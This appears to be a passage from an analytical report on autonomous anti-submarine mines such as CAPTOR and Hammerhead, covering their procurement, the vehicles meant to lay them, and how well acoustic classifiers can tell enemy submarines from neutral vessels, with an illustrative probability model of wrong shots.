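Meanwhile, the price of a CAPTOR rose to about $377,000 by fiscal year 1986, more than three times the 1978 figure. American consumer prices rose by about two-thirds over the same period, so the real cost roughly doubled, unless the two figures cover different things. An article for the Naval Submarine League, an American association that promotes submarines, gives a price of about $350,000 in 1985 and argues that the weapon's high cost and narrow purpose confined it to a few parts of the world.

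The article also reports that Thomas Hartnett, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, "could not believe" that the Navy had requested no sea mines in its budget for fiscal year 1987. Other purchases had taken priority, and the Navy had cut its plans for CAPTOR. Production ended in 1986, six years after GAO had called for more.

The end of the Cold War removed most of the remaining case for CAPTOR. By 2001 the National Research Council was calling it obsolescent, and the Navy was withdrawing most of its stock but keeping a small number indefinitely. Sources usually date the end of CAPTOR's service to 2001 as well. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Reimagine Offensive Mining* later lists it among the submarine-launched mines the Navy had withdrawn.

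The Navy had no replacement ready. It considered a modified CAPTOR for its Littoral Sea Mine, a weapon for coastal waters, but cancelled that programme. It then proposed SUBSTRIKE, a mine for use only against submarines, but did not fund it. Government work on mine development also fell, from about 240 person-years in 1987 to 36 in 2000, with none planned for 2002. The National Research Council concluded that the American ability to lay mines was "vanishing" and recommended rebuilding it.

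### Russian and Chinese weapons

Russia and China have weapons that work similarly, but there is much less public evidence about them. The mechanisms differ mainly in how much the weapon still has to calculate after launch.

An unguided rising mine does not search for its target after launch, because its circuits have already fixed the point it heads for. This can work because the trip is short. A rocket climbing 200 metres at 50 metres per second would arrive in four seconds, and a submarine at 10 knots would move about 20 metres in that time, a fraction of its own length. CAPTOR's torpedo might travel for minutes, so it has to search for the target itself. To keep the trip short, however, the rising mine has to lie almost underneath the target's route.

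The Russian continental-shelf mine in the National Research Council's 2000 survey falls between the two because it launches a homing rocket. The container still selects the target, but the rocket can correct an error in the predicted trajectory. It presumably has only seconds to do so, which leaves little time for the repeated searches a Mark 46 can make.

The Soviet Navy also had a closer counterpart to CAPTOR, the PMT-1, a mine that released a homing torpedo against submarines. It reportedly entered service in 1972, when Goodyear was only beginning work on CAPTOR. If the date is right, CAPTOR was not the first weapon of its kind.

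The evidence for China mostly consists of weapon types and names. Marine Technology News, for example, reports encapsulated torpedoes and rising mines. Western writers often single out the EM-52, a rising mine that China reportedly designed to attack surface ships. Such reports make it likely that the weapons exist, but they give little reliable information about the steps between detection and launch, such as whether a container confirms a contact with active sonar or which contacts trigger a launch.

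CAPTOR was designed to attack submarines, so its tests had to reject everything on the surface, which protected merchant ships as a side effect. A mine built to attack surface ships cannot use that test and needs another way to tell a warship from a tanker.

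## Hammerhead and the underwater vehicles meant to lay it

Hammerhead attacks submarines much as CAPTOR does, by releasing a homing torpedo from a moored container. Its torpedo and electronics are newer, but the larger change is that the Navy wants an uncrewed underwater vehicle to lay it.

### What the Navy asked for

The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which buys the Navy's ships and many of its weapons, asked companies for proposals in February 2021. Its notice, *Hammerhead Program* (2021), describes a "moored-torpedo variant mine system for intermediate to deep depths" that can "detect, classify, and defeat" submarines. Later accounts often replace "defeat" with "engage". The notice gives no depths in metres.

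The concept divides the weapon into modules: a capsule containing the torpedo, others for the mooring, energy supply, sensors and communications equipment, and one for command, signal processing and decisions. The torpedo is the Mark 54, the successor to CAPTOR's Mark 46. Scott describes this version as modified for underwater launch. NAVSEA treats the torpedo as existing hardware, so most of the development work is on the container.

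NAVSEA's minimum set of modules is the capsule, the energy supply, the mooring and the torpedo. It leaves out the sensors, the decision electronics and the communications. Perhaps the Navy was considering fields in which one sensing unit serves several capsules, which would save money but require reliable messages between the unit and the capsules. The omission could also just be loose drafting.

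The U.S. Navy's earlier *Mine Development* (2019), a budget exhibit justifying the spending to Congress, describes a planned minefield that would keep its "resilience even as weapons are expended". A CAPTOR barrier would have had a gap after each launch. Overlapping coverage or shared sensors could help, but the exhibit doesn't specify which the Navy had in mind.

### What is public about its autonomy

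According to the U.S. Navy's official fact file *US Navy Mines* (2025), Hammerhead "detects passing submarines and launches its torpedo to destroy the threat". In that description, no person acts between detection and launch. The fact file also classes Hammerhead as an influence mine, and all influence mines, including those of 1939, are autonomous in this sense.

The word "classify" is harder to interpret. In sonar work it means deciding what sort of thing a contact is, such as a submarine, a trawler or a whale. A weapon could do this well without identifying whose submarine it had found. NAVSEA's public notice doesn't list the classes Hammerhead must distinguish, and NAVSEA kept some requirements in a classified annex for approved bidders.

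Trade publications make stronger claims about Hammerhead than the Navy does. In *Medusa & Hammerhead to Modernize Underwater Mining*, Lundquist, a retired Navy captain, calls the weapon "fully autonomous" and writes that it waits for "pre-set specific target signatures". Defence Blog's *U.S. Navy to increase production of anti-submarine mines* says it launches at a target "confirmed as a hostile submarine". Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy expands production of GDMS Hammerhead undersea warfare system* says it has "machine autonomy". None of the three articles cites a Navy document for these phrases, and Lundquist's also names the wrong torpedo for CAPTOR.

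NAVSEA's notice, the budget exhibit and the fact file do not mention machine learning or artificial intelligence, and any claim that Hammerhead uses AI to recognise submarines is unconfirmed. It might well use a trained classifier, but that is a guess based on its having been designed in the 2020s.

The evidence is better that the Navy wanted to keep some control over Hammerhead after laying it. The 2019 exhibit includes remote control to "activate/deactivate and/or change targeting parameters", along with money to study the security of the link. With this control, Hammerhead would be among the weapons that are armed but can be recalled, and planners could correct outdated settings. The concept still included the communications module in 2021.

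The published documents don't show whether the Hammerheads the Navy is now buying include remote control, how far a message can travel, or whether the weapon can acknowledge one. They also don't give a dwell time or describe what happens when the battery runs down. Defence Blog's "extended periods" could mean weeks or years. Public sources therefore don't establish whether, or when, a Hammerhead that receives no messages will disable itself.

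### From an industry day to 188 weapons

The programme began in fiscal year 2018 with technology from an earlier research project, the Advanced Undersea Weapon System. In 2019 the Navy expected to sign a contract by mid-2020 and to have its first usable weapons by September 2024. The start had already slipped, so Congress had cut about $4 million from that year's funding.

Sixteen companies attended an online industry day in April 2020, where Rear Admiral Casey Moton, whose office ran the programme, said of the fleet, "they want it today, they need it today". NAVSEA (2020) expected to order up to 30 prototypes and to receive working ones by the end of fiscal year 2023. According to Scott, the formal request in February 2021 was for five, with prices for up to 80 more.

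General Dynamics Mission Systems won the contract on 30 September 2021, according to NAVSEA's award notice. The contract was worth $92.9 million, or up to $275.6 million with options. News reports usually date it to 2022 because the company did not announce it until March of that year (General Dynamics Mission Systems, 2022).

*N0002421C6425*, the contract's page in the procurement database HigherGov, lists a second bidder and the next awards. The Navy added $14.1 million for design work in April 2022 and $20.7 million for Hammerhead units in June 2024. The first contract used research funds, but the 2024 money came from the budget for buying weapons, so the Navy was by then starting to buy the weapon as well as develop it. General Dynamics Mission Systems (2024) expected to complete the 2024 order by June 2026.

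The $21.5 million modification came in March 2026, along with a notice of larger orders to follow. According to Defence Blog, the fleet needed the extra weapons starting in fiscal year 2027. Defense Daily's *Navy To Increase Hammerhead Mine Orders* reports that the Navy was also acquiring a complete technical data package. Such a package contains the drawings and specifications that another manufacturer would need to build the weapon, so without it the Navy has only one supplier.

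The large order followed in the summer. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that it was worth $229.7 million and covered 188 weapons and eight sets of support equipment. Naval Today's *US Navy orders additional Hammerhead anti-submarine mine systems* (2026), published in September, dates the work from August 2026 to late 2028. The Navy held no competition, partly because the data package was still incomplete.

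That is about $1.2 million per weapon, excluding support equipment. CAPTOR's 1986 price of $377,000 would be roughly $1.1 million in today's money, so the two prices look similar. But the Hammerhead figure may not include the torpedo. HigherGov's *Maritime Mines*, a summary of the mine budget, lists "payloads" separately from the encapsulated systems. The Department of War's *FY 2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan* sets aside $72 million for 54 Mark 54 kits, or about $1.3 million each. If the Navy pays for the torpedo separately at a similar price, a complete Hammerhead costs around $2.5 million, more than twice CAPTOR's inflation-adjusted price.

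The Navy's budget for buying mines has grown quickly to pay for Hammerhead and other weapons. The Navy spent $9.3 million in fiscal year 2023 and $58.7 million in 2024, received $100.1 million for 2025, and requested $179.4 million for 2026. HigherGov's summary attributes the increase for Hammerhead to demand from Indo-Pacific Command, which is responsible for American forces in the western Pacific. It doesn't give Hammerhead's share of the total.

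The order for 188 weapons draws on fiscal 2025 funds but costs more than double that year's entire budget line for mines. The extra money probably came from the July 2025 spending law, which provided another $500 million for maritime mines.

The Navy has ordered 188 Hammerheads but appears to have published no figures for how often the container detects a submarine, misses one or releases its torpedo at something else. The 2019 schedule put the operational test, in which a weapon has to work under realistic conditions, between April and September 2024. No results appear to be public, though the Navy may have good classified ones. It still listed Hammerhead as developmental in May 2025. In an undated notice, NAVSEA sought another 42,000 hours of engineering, about twenty people's work for a year, largely for a modified version called MOD 1. It warned that production could not begin without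 that work.

### How a vehicle lays a mine

The Navy planned a full rehearsal for a related weapon, the Mark 68 Clandestine Delivered Mine, which sits on the bottom in shallow water. The 2019 exhibit lists the stages as weapon build-up, loading, transit, delivery, arming sequence, target detection and a simulated firing. A Hammerhead would go through much the same stages and would also have to deploy a mooring.

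Before departure, a crew loads the weapons and enters a route with a release point for each one. The vehicle leaves from a pier, or from a ship or submarine if it is small enough, and travels underwater to the first point. There it releases a weapon, adjusts its buoyancy and balance for the lost weight, records its estimated position, and continues to the next point.

The main attraction of laying mines with an uncrewed underwater vehicle is that it can be done secretly without endangering a crew. Aircraft show up on radar, and anyone nearby can see a surface ship. A crewed submarine is much harder to find, but it puts more than a hundred people in danger and can't do anything else while it is laying mines. A government might be more willing to send an uncrewed vehicle than a submarine into a rival's home waters.

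Navigation is harder, because satellite positioning signals don't penetrate seawater. Between fixes, an underwater vehicle estimates its position from its measured speed and heading, and errors accumulate. A constant heading error of one degree puts it 1.7 kilometres off course after 100 kilometres. Good instruments have much smaller errors, but even a tenth of a degree puts it about 170 metres off. The vehicle can come up for a satellite fix, which exposes it briefly, or compare the depth beneath it with a chart where a good one exists.

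An error of a few hundred metres would make little difference to Hammerhead's chance of hitting a submarine, since its torpedo searches for the target, but it matters more to whoever has to recover the weapon. The area they must search grows with the square of the error in the recorded position, from less than a hectare at 50 metres to nearly 80 hectares at 500 metres. A field laid a kilometre or two out of place could also extend into a neutral state's waters, or into the lane assigned to the navy's own submarines.

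A submarine's navigator can make the same mistakes, but the crew may notice that the water is too shallow, or that merchant ships are passing where the plan showed none, and can abandon the job. Software can check for such mismatches only if a programmer thought of them. Some errors are also hard to spot in the log afterwards. If the vehicle starts from a wrong position, every weapon will be displaced by the same amount, so the recorded field will still look regular.

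The log may be lost with the vehicle. If a vehicle sinks on its way home without having sent a report, its owner knows the planned positions but not how many weapons it laid, or whether it reached the area at all. This uncertainty is a nuisance in wartime but a serious problem for whoever clears the minefield later.

### Orca

The Navy's first choice of vehicle was Orca, Boeing's extra-large uncrewed underwater vehicle (XLUUV). Orca is about the size of a subway car, and the Navy wanted it to lay Hammerheads covertly, among other tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2025). The Navy bought five prototypes in fiscal year 2019 and later added a vehicle for testing and training.

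In September 2022 GAO found that Orca was at least $242 million, or 64 percent, over its original cost estimate and at least three years late. GAO also criticised the Navy for not requiring Boeing to show that it was ready to build the vehicles before construction began. The Navy blamed "contractor challenges and supplier issues" and moved the deliveries to fiscal years 2023 to 2025. It still planned to buy another Orca each year from 2026 to 2029, at prices rising from $113.3 million to $120.4 million. At the lower price, one Orca costs about as much as 93 Hammerheads at the average price in the latest order.

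Those purchases now look unlikely. In June 2025 GAO reported that, because of the delays, the Navy might never make Orca a programme of record, meaning a project with an established place in the long-term budget (Defense Daily, *GAO Says Navy To Merge MUSV and LUSV Programs*). Defense Daily's later *Spending Plan Outlines How Navy Seeks To Expand UUV Production* describes the Pentagon's spending plan for the 2025 law as confirmation that the Navy is moving away from the vehicle. The plan allots $1.3 billion to several kinds of underwater vehicle, part of it for production contracts for at least two commercial XLUUVs. The existing Orcas may still be useful for trials, and they could presumably lay some mines in an emergency.

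Some of Orca's problems were specific to the program, but GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a wider pattern in which Navy leaders' priorities change and uncrewed systems get little money because they compete with ships, submarines and aircraft carriers for funding. A commercial replacement for Orca would face the same competition, although the 2025 law gives it an initial advantage.

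General Dynamics is due to finish the 188 Hammerheads by October 2028, but the Orca, the vehicle that was supposed to carry them, has an uncertain future, and its replacements are at an early stage. If all five Orca prototypes worked and each could carry six Hammerheads, a number chosen only for illustration, some would have to make seven trips to lay the whole order.

HigherGov's summary of the fiscal 2025 budget mentions surface vessels as well as underwater vehicles for laying Hammerhead. A surface vessel would be good enough for a barrier in friendly waters, but the Navy would lose most of the secrecy it asked for in 2021.

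### The Mark 67 and MEDUSA

American submarines can already mine shallow water from a distance with the Mark 67 submarine-launched mobile mine, which reuses the body of the old Mark 37 torpedo. The Navy first deployed the Mark 67 in 1987, and sailors loaded one onto the submarine USS *Annapolis* at Guam in May 2022. In May 2025, the Mark 67 and the Quickstrike series were the only two types of mine in American service. The Navy is also reusing Mark 67 warheads in the Mark 68.

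MEDUSA, the Mining Expendable Delivery Unmanned Submarine Asset, separates the vehicle from the mine, which are a single object in the Mark 67. A submarine would launch the medium-sized vehicle from a torpedo tube, and it would carry a mine to a position far from the submarine. General Dynamics is developing it from its Bluefin-21, an existing underwater vehicle. According to Lundquist, the first contract is worth $15.9 million, with options to $58.1 million through 2032. The Department of War's plan funds designing and building prototypes, so MEDUSA is well behind Hammerhead.

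Keeping the mine and the vehicle separate means the Navy could change the mine without redesigning the vehicle, and MEDUSA might eventually work from other uncrewed vehicles as well as submarines. The drawback is that an "expendable" vehicle can't bring back its log, so any record of where it actually left the mine depends on a message sent under water or from the surface. Lundquist writes that MEDUSA can place its payload "accurately and clandestinely", but he gives no figure for the accuracy and doesn't explain whether the vehicle reports its final position. If it stays silent to protect the submarine, the Navy will have to rely on the planned position.

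It is also unclear whether MEDUSA will carry Hammerhead, because published descriptions refer only to a mine payload. A container with a Mark 54 torpedo, a mooring and enough energy for a long wait would be a lot to carry for a vehicle that has to fit inside a torpedo tube. A smaller bottom mine seems more likely. MEDUSA would then take over the Mark 67's role, and larger vehicles would have to deliver Hammerhead.

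### Seabed Sentry and Copperhead-M

CAPTOR and Hammerhead each combine detection and attack in a single weapon. Anduril, an American defence company, sells separate products for the two tasks. Its Seabed Sentry is a sensor node that listens from the seabed but cannot attack a submarine it detects. Its Copperhead-M is a munition similar to a torpedo.

During the US Navy's LANTERNFISH exercise in 2026, Ultra Maritime combined its Sea Spear listening sonar with Seabed Sentry nodes. Strachan (2026), in *From CONOPS to Kill Chains*, reports that this equipment passively detected autonomous underwater vehicles and that a floating active sonar then helped locate them. The demonstration is evidence that the nodes can serve as sensors, but the targets were small uncrewed vehicles, so it doesn't show how well the nodes would find a quiet submarine. Strachan gives no detection ranges or error rates.

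Strachan also imagines such a network in a war. Seabed nodes detect and classify a submarine, then send a report through the water to buoys, which relay it to a patrol aircraft. The crew combines this report with one from another vehicle and prepares to attack. If the communications link fails, the node's warning reaches nobody and the crew does not launch a torpedo. A Hammerhead that is already armed can attack without receiving any message.

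The ordinary Copperhead is an unarmed vehicle for work such as inspecting infrastructure and monitoring the environment. *Anduril unveils 'Copperhead' line of autonomous underwater vehicles* (Albon, 2025) reports, based on the company's announcement, that it can exceed 30 knots. Copperhead-M is the armed variant, and Anduril's larger Dive-LD and Dive-XL vehicles would carry it. Anduril says a Dive-XL could hold dozens of Copperhead-Ms in the smaller size and promises "an unprecedented level of autonomous seapower", but Albon's article gives no test data to support this sales claim.

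A Dive-XL carrying torpedoes would work much like an encapsulated torpedo with many shots if it settled on the seabed and waited for a target, though it is not a mine while it patrols. Seabed Sentry nodes could in principle signal the waiting vehicle to fire. No public test appears to have combined the two products this way, and Albon's article leaves open whether a person would have to approve a launch.

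The Pentagon is funding weapons for such vehicles, whoever makes them. Its plan for the 2025 law includes "low-cost undersea effectors" for the new commercial XLUUVs. It also provides $80 million to develop a cheaper heavyweight torpedo for "non-traditional launchers" and $120 million to buy 240. Each torpedo would cost $500,000, less than half the price of a Hammerhead.

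## How well an isolated weapon can tell an enemy from a neutral

NAVSEA asked for a Hammerhead that can classify submarines, but it has published no error rates, and classification is only part of the problem. To attack only enemies, a weapon alone on the seabed has to detect a vessel, tell whether it is a submarine or a surface ship, identify its class, and determine whether it is hostile now.

Sensors can help with the first three. A vessel's size, depth and machinery all affect the signals that reach the weapon, but two classes of submarine differ much less from each other than a submarine does from empty water.

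Whether a vessel is currently hostile depends on facts that a weapon's sensors cannot detect. Countries export submarines, for example, and Russia, China, India, Iran, Vietnam and Algeria have all operated the Kilo class. A weapon that identified a Kilo perfectly would still not have established which navy it belonged to. A vessel whose crew has surrendered may sound the same as it did an hour earlier. Nor can the sensors detect a ceasefire, like the one in the earlier example of a field laid in March. The legal duty to distinguish lawful targets from other vessels depends on facts of this kind.

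Planners can reduce the risk of attacking a neutral by laying the weapon where they expect only enemies, or by loading it with recordings of particular enemy submarines. Recognising an individual submarine would establish its nationality, at least as of the day the planners loaded the recording, but would not reveal a later surrender or ceasefire.

### One torpedo and 180 days

Even a low error rate can produce a high risk of hitting the wrong vessel. In an example with invented numbers, a weapon has one torpedo and an arming window of 180 days. Its owner expects two enemy submarines and 40 other contacts to come within range in that time. The weapon accepts a passing enemy submarine as a target with probability 0.8 and wrongly accepts any other contact with probability 0.02, so on average it correctly ignores 98 percent of other contacts.

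With unlimited torpedoes, the weapon would on average accept 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 enemy submarines and 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 other contacts, for a total of 2.4. A third of the contacts it accepted would not be enemies, because other contacts outnumber enemy submarines by 20 to 1.

With a single torpedo, only the first acceptance matters, and there may not be one. If vessels arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate, their arrivals follow what statisticians call a Poisson process. The chance of no acceptance in 180 days is then e^−2.4, or about 9 percent, which leaves a 91 percent chance that the weapon fires. The first acceptance is as likely to be wrong as any other, so:

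P(shot at a non-target) = (1 − e^−2.4) × (0.8 / 2.4) ≈ 0.91 × 0.33 ≈ 0.30

If the false acceptance rate is reduced to 0.002, the expected number of wrong acceptances falls to 0.08 and the total to 1.68. The weapon then fires with probability 1 − e^−1.68, or 81 percent. About one shot in 21 is wrong, so the chance of a shot at a non-target falls to about 4 percent. The owner also benefits, because the chance that the torpedo goes to an enemy rises from 61 to 77 percent.

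That improvement assumes every other contact is equally easy to reject. Suppose one of the 40 is a neutral submarine of the same class as the enemy's, which the weapon accepts just as readily, with probability 0.8. Expected wrong acceptances rise from 0.08 to about 0.88, and the chance of a wrong shot rises back to 32 percent.

A ceasefire has a similar effect. If the war ends on day 90 and the former enemy's submarines keep passing at the same rate, every acceptance after that day is wrong. The better classifier then has a 27 percent chance of firing at a vessel it should have left alone. Even a classifier that accepted only the enemy's submarines would have a 25 percent chance.

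| Hypothetical case | Shot at an enemy | Shot at a non-target | No shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance 0.02 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| False acceptance 0.002 | 77% | 4% | 19% |
| 0.002, with one neutral submarine of the enemy's class | 59% | 32% | 8% |
| 0.002, with a ceasefire on day 90 | 54% | 27% | 19% |

The model also treats each pass as independent. In practice, a ferry that resembles a target on one pass will probably resemble one on the next, so the weapon would repeatedly mistake the same few vessels for targets.

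### Experiments on ship sounds

Public research on recognising vessels by sound mostly concerns merchant ships. Researchers typically turn a few seconds of sound into a spectrogram, a picture of its energy at each frequency over time, and train a neural network to identify the type of ship from it. They mostly use two collections of recordings. ShipsEar has about three hours of recordings from near the port of Vigo in Spain. DeepShip has 47 hours from 265 cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs in the Strait of Georgia, near Vancouver.

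Reported accuracy is high. In *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took a network trained on 300,000 hours of human speech, retrained it on ship noise, and got more than 99 percent accuracy on both collections. In *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) matched that accuracy on ShipsEar with a network of only 183,000 parameters. They also ran simpler classifiers on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, so a weapon's limited computing power need not be the main obstacle.

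Soti and colleagues doubted their own result because the usual version of ShipsEar comes as five-second clips without enough information to show which recording each came from. If clips from one recording are in both the training and test sets, a network can score well by memorising the recording. When the team kept all the clips from each DeepShip recording in the same set, their small network's F1 score, which penalises both missed and mistaken identifications, was only 0.72 out of 1. A network about 71 times larger did worse in validation. The team also tried to reproduce a published DeepShip accuracy of 95 percent. Their version reached 99 percent on the training recordings and 62 percent on the others, though the original paper omitted some details they needed.

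Even when the training and test sets use different recordings, ships that appear in both can inflate accuracy. In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) put each vessel in only one set, which reduced accuracy from 71 to 59 percent on DeepShip and from 89 to 42 percent on VTUAD, a smaller collection from the same waters. They then assembled recordings of 4,218 vessels, by far the most varied of the three collections. Their best network distinguished four ship types and background noise with 66.5 percent accuracy when tested on unfamiliar vessels, and it confused cargo ships with tankers most often.

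More data improves performance slowly. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of different vessels added about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of audio added only about one. If the gains from adding vessels continued at that rate, reaching 90 percent would take recordings of some two million ships, many times the world's merchant fleet. Better methods may well reach 90 percent sooner.

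Results also depend on when and where the recordings were made. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) introduced a test in which models train on DeepShip recordings up to November 2017 and are tested on later ones. *ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) used the same dates, also kept any vessel from appearing in both sets, and reached 62 percent at best. Because the *ONCship* test changes both the period and the ships, it doesn't isolate the effect of season.

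The evidence is more direct for a change of site. *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Ding and Jiang, 2026) reports that a basic network was 69 percent accurate on DeepShip, but 47 percent accurate when trained on DeepShip and tested on the Spanish recordings. The paper's improved method reached 75 percent on the Spanish recordings. Huang and colleagues report a much better result for the same change of site. Their speech-trained network correctly identified 97 percent of full recordings, compared with 53 to 70 percent for ordinary networks. But this test had only 30 recordings, all of passenger ships, so a network that leaned towards answering "passenger ship" would do well on it.

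### Unfamiliar vessels and individual hulls

A cautious designer would have the weapon hold fire whenever a sound doesn't match any it was trained on. Hu and colleagues tested how well their method rejected unfamiliar sounds by including ship types and background noise that were missing from the training data. On the Spanish recordings, it rejected 58 percent of the unknown clips and classified the other 42 percent as ship types it had learned. It also rejected about a quarter of the clips it should have recognised.

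Many of those rejections had more to do with the individual ship than with its type. In the Canadian tests, the method rejected 58 percent of clips from new ship types, 45 percent from new ships of familiar types, and 30 percent from ships in its training data. A weapon with this weakness would often ignore an enemy submarine that nobody had recorded, even if it had good recordings of her sister ships. Loosening the match to include that submarine would also make the weapon mistake more neutrals for enemies.

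Recognising individual hulls would be more useful, since a hull belongs to a known navy. Cao and colleagues trained a network to identify which of 50 ships produced a ten-second clip, and it was right 53 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for guessing. All the test clips came from those 50 ships, so the test did not show whether the network could recognise that a ship was not among them.

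Tyagi (2026), in *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise*, tested a network on the harder task of matching a ship's passage with an earlier passage by the same ship, using ships that were absent from its training. The network ranked the right ship first in 25 percent of 96 trials. An automated version of the traditional method, which compares the steady tones of a ship's machinery, scored 26 percent, and the two combined scored 35 percent. The network had appeared to score 41 percent before Tyagi removed duplicate recordings of the same passage. On a second group of hydrophones, with seven ships that were new to it, the network did no better than chance.

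Tyagi recommends using the system to give a human analyst a shortlist. The right ship was among the first ten candidates about half the time, but a weapon that decides alone has no analyst to check them.

None of these percentages can be used directly in the calculation above. The tests mostly score clips of a few seconds, while a weapon can listen for minutes as a vessel approaches. Longer listening helps. When Soti and colleagues combined the clips from each recording, one classifier's F1 score rose from 0.62 to 0.70. But more listening can't correct the error if a ship sounds like the wrong type throughout. The classifiers also had to identify the kind of merchant ship, and telling a submarine from a freighter may be much easier. Still, the results give a strong reason to distrust any error rate measured on vessels, or at a site, already included in the classifier's training data.

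### What the recordings leave out about submarines

The big Canadian collections take their labels from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio broadcasts in which ships give their identity and position. A submerged submarine can't broadcast AIS, so it can't be labelled in these collections. ONCship has a "military" label, but it covers only about 11 of the 3,107 labelled hours and doesn't distinguish a frigate from a supply vessel. As *QiandaoEar22* (2024) notes, secrecy restricts access to many recordings from military facilities.

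The recording conditions also make classification easier. Hashemi and colleagues used ships within two kilometres of the hydrophone and left out moments when two were that close together. An anti-submarine weapon may have to pick out a vessel designed to be quiet, several kilometres away, while a tanker passes overhead.

Navies have large private libraries of submarine sounds, and their classifiers may be much better than any in the open literature. But they can't record thousands of different submarines, because only a few hundred exist. If variety matters as much for submarines as Hashemi and colleagues found it does for merchant ships, longer recordings of the same few submarines would be a poor substitute for recordings of different ones.

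Simulation is the obvious way to fill the gap. In *UA-Bench*, Sun, An and colleagues (2026) used mathematical models of sound sources, including naval vessels and underwater vehicles, to generate 375,051 clips, and passed each through a simulated ocean. Nine openly available audio-language models scored between 2 and 13 percent on the benchmark, where guessing would score 7.7 percent. None of the nine had special training in underwater sound, so their scores are weak evidence of how a purpose-built classifier would perform. A high score would also have been hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues point out that the benchmark measures recognition of categories the generator defines, and a real submarine may not match the generator's mathematical model.

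### Signatures that change

*MUTE-DSS* (2025), a study of quieter ship routes, explains that a vessel's noise depends on its speed. However, the parts of that noise don't all change by the same amount. *A Methodology for Characterizing Underwater Radiated Noise from Submerged Electric Vehicles* (2026) reports measurements of a small electric vehicle as it slowed from 2.8 to 1.8 metres per second. One tone near 1 kilohertz fell by about 14 decibels, to less than a twentieth of its former power, while another family of tones fell by 8 to 11 decibels. A classifier therefore can't correct for speed just by scaling its whole stored noise pattern up or down.

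A refit could likewise change only part of a submarine's signature. Tyagi calls speed the most serious gap in his evaluation because none of the public collections he used includes the same ships at a range of recorded speeds.

The sea also changes the sound on its way to the weapon. Water temperature bends the sound's path, and the temperature layers differ between March and August. Software could try to adjust to such changes after the weapon is laid, but it could adjust to the wrong thing. Hu and colleagues found that several existing methods fell from about 72 to 42 percent accuracy when the clips arrived in their natural order, one ship at a time. After many clips in a row from a single vessel, the software had adjusted to that vessel instead of to the sea. Their own method avoids much of this by keeping the software's most important parts fixed. Adjustment would also create a supervision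 problem, because by August the weapon would no longer be using the criteria that planners approved in March.

### Why a friendly submarine doesn't simply answer

Aircraft can identify themselves by a system called identification friend or foe. A radar sends a coded question, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. NATO had no standard underwater equivalent when its centre for operations in confined and shallow waters (COE CSW) published *Identification of Friendly Submarines*. The centre was developing one with German military engineers, based on digital underwater communication equipment, and expected the standard in 2018.

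That standard now exists, and COE CSW reports successful trials off Portugal in 2021 with the German research ship *Planet* and the Portuguese submarine *Tridente*. NATO has also approved JANUS, a common signalling format that lets underwater devices announce their presence. CMRE, the alliance's maritime research centre, reports a new version in 2024. So missing technology is no longer the main reason for the lack of a routine reply.

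A submarine relies mainly on concealment for protection, and answering a weapon's acoustic challenge would reveal the submarine's position to anyone listening. Sending the challenge would also reveal the weapon, to an enemy as readily as to a friend. The weapon would need valid codes for its whole arming window, and those codes could be compromised if someone recovered it from the seabed.

Even a perfect identification system could only pick out friends. An enemy submarine would stay silent, but so would a neutral one without the codes or a friendly one with a broken transmitter. A weapon that treated silence as proof of hostility would reduce the risk to its owner's submarines but not to any others.

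In practice, navies rely mainly on keeping friendly submarines apart. Hydro International's *The Prevention of Mutual Interference Within the Subsea Littoral* describes how a submarine operating authority collects notice of planned movements in its area and reroutes boats that might meet. An authority that knew about a minefield could presumably steer its own and allied submarines around it. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that these authorities have worked well for decades and that "everybody participates voluntarily but willingly" (openparliament.ca).

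In February 2009, a British and a French submarine, both on nuclear deterrent patrols, collided in the Atlantic. Hydro International attributes the accident partly to France's absence from NATO's arrangements for sharing submarine routes and partly to how quiet both boats were. The two navies were friendly and had good reason to avoid each other. A neutral navy is less likely to share its submarines' routes, and a government that wants to keep its minefield secret won't warn others about it.

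### How "uncluttered" the sea is

Some experts expect fully autonomous weapons to appear first at sea because it is relatively "uncluttered". UNIDIR traces this expectation to writers including the military ethicist George Lucas. On this view, a weapon has fewer chances to hit a civilian in open ocean than in a city, so the sea is a safer place to try out autonomy.

The arithmetic supports the reasoning. If only 4 other contacts pass the hypothetical weapon instead of 40, the chance of a wrong shot falls from 30 percent to about 4 percent, the same reduction as making the classifier ten times better. But with 400 other contacts and the original error rate, 83 percent of weapons would fire at the wrong target.

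The traffic where the weapon lies is therefore what matters, and UNIDIR's main objection is that the sea's average emptiness is a poor guide to local traffic. The paper compares the sea to outer space, which is almost entirely empty but has a few very crowded orbits. The parts of the sea that navies care about most are often busy or disputed, such as the Red Sea and the waters around contested islands in the South and East China Seas. A navy lays mines where it expects ships or submarines to pass, and geography funnels enemy and other vessels through the same straits.

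The claim is more convincing for deep anti-submarine weapons than for mines in general. If the weapon reliably ignores the surface, as CAPTOR's designers intended, almost all merchant traffic can be left out of the calculation. Few submerged contacts remain, and many are animals or uncrewed vehicles, so a mistake might waste a torpedo and destroy a survey robot without killing anyone. But the others include neutral and friendly submarines, which carry dozens of people and sometimes a nuclear reactor. As the third row of the table shows, one of them can undo most of the benefit of an otherwise excellent classifier.

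Traffic in the deep sea is also increasing. Hydro International lists commercial vehicles that inspect pipelines and survey the seabed, research vehicles, and private submarines for tourists. It also describes academic institutions that unknowingly placed acoustic buoys where submarines regularly operated. UNIDIR expects autonomy to add to the traffic by letting navies and companies put many more objects in the water. Hydro International found no body that oversees civilian movements under water as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for flights. A planner can count merchant ships from their AIS broadcasts but has no comparable record of what moves below them, so the 40 in the calculation would be a guess.

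## Time limits set before laying: arming delays, sterilization and self-neutralization

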